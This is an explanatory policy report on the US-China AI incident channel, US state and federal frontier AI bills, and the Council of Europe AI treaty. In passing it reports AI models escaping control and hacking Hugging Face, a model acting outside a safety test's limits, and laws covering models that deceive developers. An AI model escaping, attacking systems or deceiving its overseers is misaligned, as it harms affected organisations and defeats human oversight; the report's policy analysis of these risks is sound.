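Because China is outside the institutes' network, the United States and China have to settle most AI safety terms directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early December they had said little publicly about how it would work, and it was unclear whether the channel was running.

### From Geneva to Washington

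President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

In Peru in November 2024, the two leaders did agree on one narrow point, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The promise required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to give up that control, and it included no way to verify compliance.

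Talks resumed under President Trump. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

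Diplomats and national security officials had led the AI talks in Geneva. Moving the talks into trade consultations was practical because trade officials were already in their eighth round of meetings. But it could make cooperation on AI depend on a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed to. The table compares the wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with the White House text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

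| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list does not use it. The wording could matter if the two governments ever write detailed rules, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and under that definition none of the incidents of 2026 would need reporting.

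### The November meetings

Bessent described the agenda more fully in a New York speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. These exchanges would go further than a warning system, since shared testing practices could later support a common rule. But the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's report on the same speech, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026).

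Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It did not explain what the guardrails were. The article also said the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce, while Reuters described the truce's fate as a matter for their next meeting. This discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the article's account of the AI agreement.

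Bessent was more specific the next day in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different commitments, because a drone that picks a single target is making a military decision but probably not taking a major military action.

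The official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to communicate more, prevent security risks from AI and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails, the incident channel or military decisions. If Bessent's version is right, the two countries have extended their 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to much of warfare. But both governments put the 2024 promise in writing, while the new one so far rests on an American official's description.

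It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent said on November 10 that work on a new round had begun, and that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI there, but they also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for the details of incident reports. China's commerce ministry announced that a new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on November 13 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). No similar announcement about the AI dialogue is known.

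### What a working channel needs

Officials who receive a warning need to know what it means and how to respond. The table lists what the two governments would have to decide in advance and what they have made public.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and of ones affecting national security. There is no published threshold. |
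| Who reports? | Each government warns the other. Neither summit text names an agency or contact. |
| How fast? | Bessent said the warnings should be timely. There is no published deadline. |
| What must a report contain? | Nothing |
| What happens next? | Nothing |

The events of 2026 show how hard it could be to define an incident. When OpenAI's models broke out and hacked Hugging Face in July, they had no known Chinese target. The attack would have met a threshold based on loss of control, but not one based on harm to the other country. The loss-of-control threshold would also have applied to China. Welch, writing for the German Marshall Fund, lists Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models found acting outside the intended limits of a safety test.

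The channel's speed also depends on how quickly companies must report incidents to their own governments, because private companies run most frontier models and will usually learn of an incident first. If a company has two weeks to report, a one-hour deadline for Washington and Beijing to notify each other would achieve little.

The response matters as much as the warning. The recipient might need technical help, or assurance that the other side is shutting the system down. Technical help can come from an unexpected source. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the company had fought the attack with an open model from China because closed American models had refused to help.

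Governments will also report some incidents more willingly than others. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, and reporting this would do China 4 units of harm, through embarrassment and by revealing something about the company's technology. If the agent is attacking American computers, there might be a 20% chance that the United States would mistake the attack for a deliberate one and retaliate, doing China 50 units of harm. The expected harm from staying silent is then 10 units, so China does better by reporting, as long as the United States believes the report. If the agent never leaves the company's own network, the chance of retaliation might be 1%. The expected harm from silence is then only 0.5 units, so China does better by not reporting.

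With these numbers, the channel would be self-enforcing for accidents that the other side was likely to notice and misread. The two governments would disclose few hidden failures, though these might reveal more about whether a company's safety methods work. Even for visible accidents, the recipient would need a reason to believe the message, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Records of the agent's actions would make the claim more credible, but sharing them would expose how the system works.

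### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis in October 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and the link began operating that August. It carried written messages because leaders speaking by telephone might misunderstand each other.

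The 1963 memorandum settled the practical details in an annex, which gave the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and provided for a backup radio link through Tangier. But neither side had to report anything. The US-China agreement specifies a subject for the messages, but its practical details remain unpublished.

Eight years later, in a 1971 agreement, the superpowers promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up permanent centers to exchange such notices, and in 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' warning before launching long-range ballistic missiles.

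The agreement on accidents is therefore a better model for an AI channel than the hotline. It defined an incident, set a deadline and specified what had to follow. The history also gives some support for starting small, since the two sides added duties to a link that began with none. But this took 25 years, and the added duties concerned warnings. The two sides negotiated limits on the weapons themselves in separate talks.

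AI incidents will be harder to report than nuclear ones. The superpowers owned their weapons and kept close track of them, whereas AI companies may not know for weeks that a model has escaped. A nuclear explosion is also hard to confuse with anything else, while an AI agent's intrusion may look like ordinary hacking.

### Why a modest channel could be useful

Two governments that have never discussed an AI accident would have to agree on basic terms during a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis happens. Welch made a similar case before the September summit, even though earlier talks had produced little but frustration.

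Regular contact between officials could also outlast the friendship between the two presidents. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen made this point about the summit as a whole, citing its emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

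The United States and China started with alerts, which came last in the plan Amodei proposed to the Security Council that week. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then create a global alert system. Starting with alerts was easier because a warning system requires neither side to give anything up, but for the same reason it is a weak test of their commitment.

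### Chips, mistrust and the cost of verification

Trump's statements are one reason to doubt that the channel will lead to stronger terms. Two days before hosting Xi at the White House, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the day of their talks, he wrote of wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). A bilateral warning channel is compatible with those views, but a shared limit on frontier models would not be. Because the channel has only two parties, either president can block any stronger term.

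The United States is also trying to slow China's progress in AI. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Loosening such controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. After the summit, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether Washington would treat an accident report as a warning or as a reason for more restrictions.

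The new limits did not stop the presidents from meeting or discussing AI, so the two policies can coexist for now. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks the countries will find it very difficult to "take aggressive action together" because they believe in AI's competitive value. The consultant George Chen, discussing farm trade, told Ng that starting with something easy could build trust between the two governments. He described AI and chips as the contentious subjects.

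China has also answered calls only when it chose to. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the US defense secretary, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link since 2008.

The policy writer Anton Leicht raises a broader objection in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay that predates the channel. Leicht argues that checking compliance with AI rules has "politically untenable costs" for both powers. Inspectors might need access to training processes and to secret model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). The countries might also have to reveal how much computing power they used, and China might have to accept oversight of smuggled chips. Researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but Leicht doubts that suspicious governments would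 trust it.

This suggests that the channel was possible because it left verification out, and that the next step could be much harder than the first. In the Beijing experiment, most groups that practiced at low stakes failed when the stakes suddenly jumped, and going from warnings to inspections would be a similar jump. But metering a data center's total computing power would reveal much less than inspecting model weights, so there may be smaller steps in between.

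Leicht also thinks diplomacy moves too slowly for AI, because governments' priorities change whenever they discover a new danger or benefit, and earlier compromises then lose their value. Leicht therefore expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry after something goes wrong, and wants experts to prepare simple proposals for those moments. The channel partly fits this prediction, since it is narrow and followed a summer of AI incidents. But Leicht also thought a "wake-up call" was becoming less likely, whereas the incidents of 2026 persuaded leading AI executives to ask for international rules. If future agreements also follow incidents, a working channel could help by giving leaders early facts and a way to negotiate.

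### Signs that the channel is growing

More meetings and friendly statements would be weak evidence of progress, because they cost almost nothing. Stronger evidence would include:

- matching definitions of an incident from both governments, with named contacts and a deadline
- joint drills, in which each side sends a test warning and the other has to respond
- a report of an embarrassing accident that the other side would probably not have discovered
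- permission for the other side to check a claim, for example by examining an agent's activity records
- a duty to act after an incident, such as shutting down the system involved

The third of these would show that a government was willing to give something up to make the channel work. The last two would turn the channel from a way of exchanging messages into a safety agreement with some depth.

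Outsiders may not see much of how the channel is used. A year without public reports could mean that nothing serious happened, that the governments shared warnings privately, or that they hid accidents. Publishing the number of warnings each year, without the details, would help distinguish the second possibility from the other two.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The channel will face a harder test if the trade truce lapses or the United States tightens its chip limits again, because China could stop answering in protest.

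## American AI laws: from a vetoed bill to transparency rules and federal proposals

The US-China channel depends on companies reporting AI incidents to their own governments. No federal law requires American companies to report them. Three states have passed laws that do, all more modest than a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024.

### What California gave up

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the two texts, using the entries *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

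| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million; some modified models; large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; many duties only for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Assess whether a model could cause critical harm before using or releasing it | Publish the company's approach to assessing catastrophic risk, and summarize the results at release |
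| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No restriction |
| Shutdown | Ability to promptly stop training and all copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Published safety plan | Required, and must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Required, and the company must follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
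| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and some advisers | Protects employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
| Liability and penalties | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%; state can also seek damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or $500 million or more in damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to describe their precautions and follow them, so a company that commits to little in its safety policy has few obligations under the law. As Charlie Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and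 in general terms.

California also greatly reduced the penalties. Under SB 1047, a developer that used $1 billion of computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first harmful violation and $300 million for each later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than SB 1047, which would have required developers to report whenever a model's escape or unrequested behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or meets another test, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law might therefore not have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

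SB 53 did add one useful duty, requiring large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because companies often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them.

### Who changed position

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on empirical study of where AI was heading. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53 follows their recommendations, and a California State Assembly committee analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

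The expert report addressed Newsom's complaint about evidence, but SB 53 still covers only models above the same computing threshold as the vetoed bill. Newsom probably signed it more because its duties were lighter than because of the report. This supports premise 1 of the argument for starting small, that parties who would refuse a demanding agreement will accept a modest one.

AI companies' positions also shifted. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic decided after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that AI companies remained divided over SB 53, and that Anthropic supported it early but would have preferred a federal standard. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported a state law requiring outside audits.

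### How California can update its law

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can't change the definitions itself, and the legislature can ignore its advice. The annual review covers only those three definitions, so it might lead to a lower computing threshold but need not consider whether companies should face audits.

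SB 1047 would have delegated more. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board, and written binding rules for auditors. The law with fewer initial requirements therefore also has a weaker procedure for adding more, although the strategy of starting small requires a stronger one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, before SB 53 became law. The original text was closer to SB 1047. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly audits, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

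Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators resisted and won back a few stronger terms. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass the agreed changes. In an accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the changes on March 27, 2026.

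The final act has no release ban or audit requirement, but it goes somewhat further than SB 53. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, repeat violations can cost $3 million, and large developers must register with the state and pay toward the cost of oversight. A new office can write further rules, including new reporting duties, without waiting for the legislature. The act is weaker than SB 53 on whistleblowers because it dropped the original's special protections for employees who report dangers.

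Hochul used California's modest law, SB 53, as a ready-made text for weakening New York's stronger bill. This was a form of lock-in, although SB 53 had no legal force in New York. But without that text, she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, argued that New York's additions proved SB 53 was "merely a first step".

Illinois went further on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline, includes whistleblower protections and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It was the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them.

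The auditors will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The law forbids a company from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being undemanding, and notes that SB 315 gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed standards that would prevent this.

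OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported. The bill required relatively little more of companies already preparing to comply with laws in California and New York, and the audits were still a year and a half away. This resembles the gradual schedule in the Beijing experiment, in which each increase was small enough for most groups to keep cooperating.

Each state could go further without the others' permission, unlike the parties to a treaty with a unanimity rule. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois), so companies would find it hard to avoid their rules by leaving.

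### Amodei's changing proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for stricter rules as models have become more capable.

- **June 2025:** Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. As The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* recounts, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a national transparency standard instead. States could pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime, and the national standard could later supersede them.
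- **June 2026:** Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.
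- **November 2026:** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for outside evaluators inside companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

Amodei supported a modest rule and then asked for more, which fits the strategy of starting small. But his record also shows how quickly a modest rule can become outdated. If Congress had adopted his 2025 proposal and barred states from going beyond it, the country would have had a standard that he considered inadequate a year later, and New York and Illinois might have been unable to add to it.

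David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping public rules for its own benefit. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied then that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and he pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

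That reply works better for small startups than for companies trying to reach the frontier. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals, Khan (2026) warns that audits and pre-release tests can add to a startup's cost of entering the top tier. The proposed waiting period would instead mostly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks's charge is about motive, and a rule that benefits Anthropic could still be a good one. Lawmakers can reduce the danger of capture by having officials, rather than the companies, choose the tests and decide who passes.

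### The federal bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft copied some of SB 53's transparency rules almost word for word and added outside audits and a federal agency that could set minimum standards for companies' safety plans. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

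The sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, whatever the company's revenue.
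2. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit.
3. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also hire a licensed organization to judge continuously whether their precautions are adequate.

In most respects the bill is much stronger than SB 53. A loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Unlike any official under the three state laws, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new findings.

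The bill also has weaknesses. It leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections. A new official at the Commerce Department could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, exempting more companies, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, called the FRONTIER Act "only the first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In August he was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill was still in committee that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Congress had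 not passed it by early December, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the session ends on January 3, 2027.

| Measure | Does it go further than SB 53? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Somewhat, but not on whistleblowers | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, mainly through audits | Signed; registration starts in January 2027, audits and safety frameworks in 2028 |
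| Great American AI Act | Yes, but it would block state rules for three years | Discussion draft; its main frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on most duties, but it would override the state laws | Introduced, not passed |

### How preemption turns a floor into a ceiling

A federal safety law can act as a floor, which lets states demand more. If it preempts state law, it also becomes a ceiling.

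Federal preemption of state AI laws can be harmful even when the federal law is stricter than every state law it replaces. Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, with California at 4, New York at 5 and Illinois at 6. A company that sells the same model everywhere might follow Illinois's rule in all three states. A federal law set at 7 would raise that standard. But if Illinois later wanted to require 9 because of a new danger, it could do so only if the federal law allowed states to set stricter rules. Otherwise, the standard would stay at 7 until Congress changed the law, which would usually require the president's agreement.

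How much authority states would lose depends on the wording of the federal law. The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock argues that courts would probably consider what a state law does as well as what it says. The Supreme Court once struck down a California law that banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs that could not walk. It reasoned that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state law about chatbots for children could be overridden if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models.

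The FRONTIER Act would block fewer kinds of state law than the draft. It covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and leaves states free to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Its summary suggests that a state might still be able to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, though companies would probably challenge the ban in court. But the bill drops the draft's three-year limit, after which states would have regained their powers automatically. That limit would have given Congress a reason to update the federal rules before it expired.

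The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states without a new law. The president warned them against regulating AI in December 2025, but they were increasingly doing so six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested each federal attempt at preemption since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state laws. If EPIC is right, states will keep their power to regulate AI unless Congress takes it away.

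### Whether to repair the federal bill

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law and AI, wanted Congress to fix the draft Great American AI Act and pass it. He argues that serious AI risks may arrive within two years and that only the federal government has the expertise and authority to handle the national security risks. Building an effective regulator takes years, so he thinks Congress should start immediately, even if the first version works poorly.

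He also thinks inaction does harm. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government was improvising with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no formal way to contest the decision beforehand. A law could set out the evidence officials need and give companies a hearing.

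Even so, Bullock judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because states could not respond to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He feared that a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework would last indefinitely. He proposed that the draft preempt only state laws that the federal rules directly replaced, protect employees who report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law, and specify what happens when a company ignores its auditor. The FRONTIER Act largely makes the first change, but it moves further from the second because it has no whistleblower protections.

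Opponents of preemption argue that Congress does not need to make this trade. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, writes that the leading states have copied one another, so the confusing patchwork that companies warn about has not appeared. More than 250 state lawmakers oppose federal efforts to override their AI laws. Knapp thinks Congress should not let this dispute delay oversight that has wider support.

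Opponents of preemption also object to its timing. OpenAI has proposed that Congress adopt the main state rules nationally and then preempt the states. Khan warns that preemption could take effect immediately, while the necessary tests, definitions and auditors would take years to develop, so the state rules would end before the federal ones worked. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by giving officials 180 days to write the most important regulations, but agencies often miss deadlines, and qualified auditors may be scarce.

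Preemption is also the main thing lawmakers can offer companies in return for accepting strict rules. Once companies have it, they have less reason to support a second, stronger law. Country C in the earlier veto example similarly lost its reason to bargain once it had the terms it wanted.

The sponsors' best argument for preemption is that the bill might not pass without it. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan agreed to it in return for real federal duties. If the choice is between the FRONTIER Act and no federal law, the emergency powers alone are a strong reason to pass the bill. But having no federal law would be less bad than it sounds, because three states enacted frontier safety laws between September 2025 and July 2026, when Congress enacted none. A safer compromise would start preemption only once the federal rules were working, and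 end it after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

The November 2026 midterm elections changed who will negotiate the next version. Many members of the incoming Congress want stricter AI rules. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and sees this as a chance to pass a modest law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect the state patchwork to disappear. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day that California's first recommendations on updating SB 53 are due.

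## European rules: a shallow treaty and a detailed law

American lawmakers began with modest state laws, while European governments tried two opposite strategies at almost the same time. In August 2024 the European Union's AI Act entered into force, with 113 articles of detailed rules. A month later the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature an AI treaty that required much less. By December 2026 the treaty had not taken effect, and the EU had postponed some of the AI Act's most important duties.

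### What the treaty asks of governments

The treaty is a framework convention on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The text from the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to:

- protect human rights and democratic processes when people develop or use AI
- give people enough information to contest decisions by AI systems that significantly affect their rights, and a way to complain
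- assess the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, test them before their first use
- consider whether to ban some uses altogether
- appoint an independent body to oversee compliance

These duties are binding, but most require governments to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a country whose laws already cover a subject may not have to change anything.

The treaty exempts much of the work on frontier models. It does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

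Governments must apply the treaty to their own agencies and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, but can change it at any time. Norway declared that it would apply the duties to companies. Ukraine chose other measures and did not specify them.

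Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will meet to discuss how it is working, recommend how to interpret it and consider additions. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining. The conference cannot fine a government or impose new duties on it.

### How the treaty got its exemptions

The negotiators had to choose between a demanding treaty and one that many countries would join. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews with participants to explain why the negotiators mostly chose wide membership. Many EU governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could accept weak terms because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway.

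The United States said it could accept binding rules only on governments' own use of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, and the Biden administration could not promise rules that it had no power to make. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country opted out, but the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and Britain, successfully insisted that it cover them only if a country opted in.

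The two sides switched roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, would have to accept limits on their security agencies in order to join. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The two most influential negotiators therefore each kept out the duties that would have been hardest to accept at home.

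Companies soon saw that the treaty would require little of them. Hoxtell reports that their attendance at the main meetings fell considerably after a draft came out in July 2023.

Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions will probably make the treaty less effective, but that its flexible terms made it easier to join and to adapt. Because the treaty states principles rather than naming particular technologies, governments and courts can apply it to new kinds of AI without amending it. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention is still in use partly for this reason. The treaty also gives countries with little experience of regulating AI a starting point and a voluntary method for assessing risks.

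Whether the concessions were worth making depends on who joins. Hoxtell thinks the United States is very unlikely to ratify the treaty under President Trump. If it doesn't, the other parties will have given up automatic coverage of companies partly to attract a country that did not join. But Canada, Japan and Britain wanted the same concession, and all three have signed. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations.

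### Adding duties later

Twenty countries and the EU had signed the treaty by October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. No further ratification was known by early December. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member countries of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member country, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Even if the other four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 1, 2027.

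Governments can add a protocol despite this delay. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on ozone before the Vienna Convention had taken effect. But when they adopted the convention, they agreed to keep negotiating a protocol on CFCs. The AI treaty does not set a date or a subject for its first protocol. Its preamble says only that "further instruments" may supplement it.

Changing the treaty itself will be harder. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it. Turkey, which has not signed the treaty, has a seat on that committee, while Canada and Japan, which have signed, do not.

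Amendments require unanimity, so seeking many members makes the treaty harder to strengthen, because each new party gains a veto over later changes. A separate protocol would avoid this problem, since unwilling countries could stay out of it.

Unanimity also protects the treaty's text from being weakened, but it doesn't protect the most important choice, which is whether a party applies the treaty's duties to companies. Norway could stop doing so by submitting a new declaration, without anyone's consent. Any party can also leave the treaty on about three months' notice.

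Hoxtell describes the treaty as open to any state, but a state that neither belongs to the Council of Europe nor helped negotiate the text needs an invitation approved by every existing party. A single party could therefore keep China out.

### Framework conventions designed for AI

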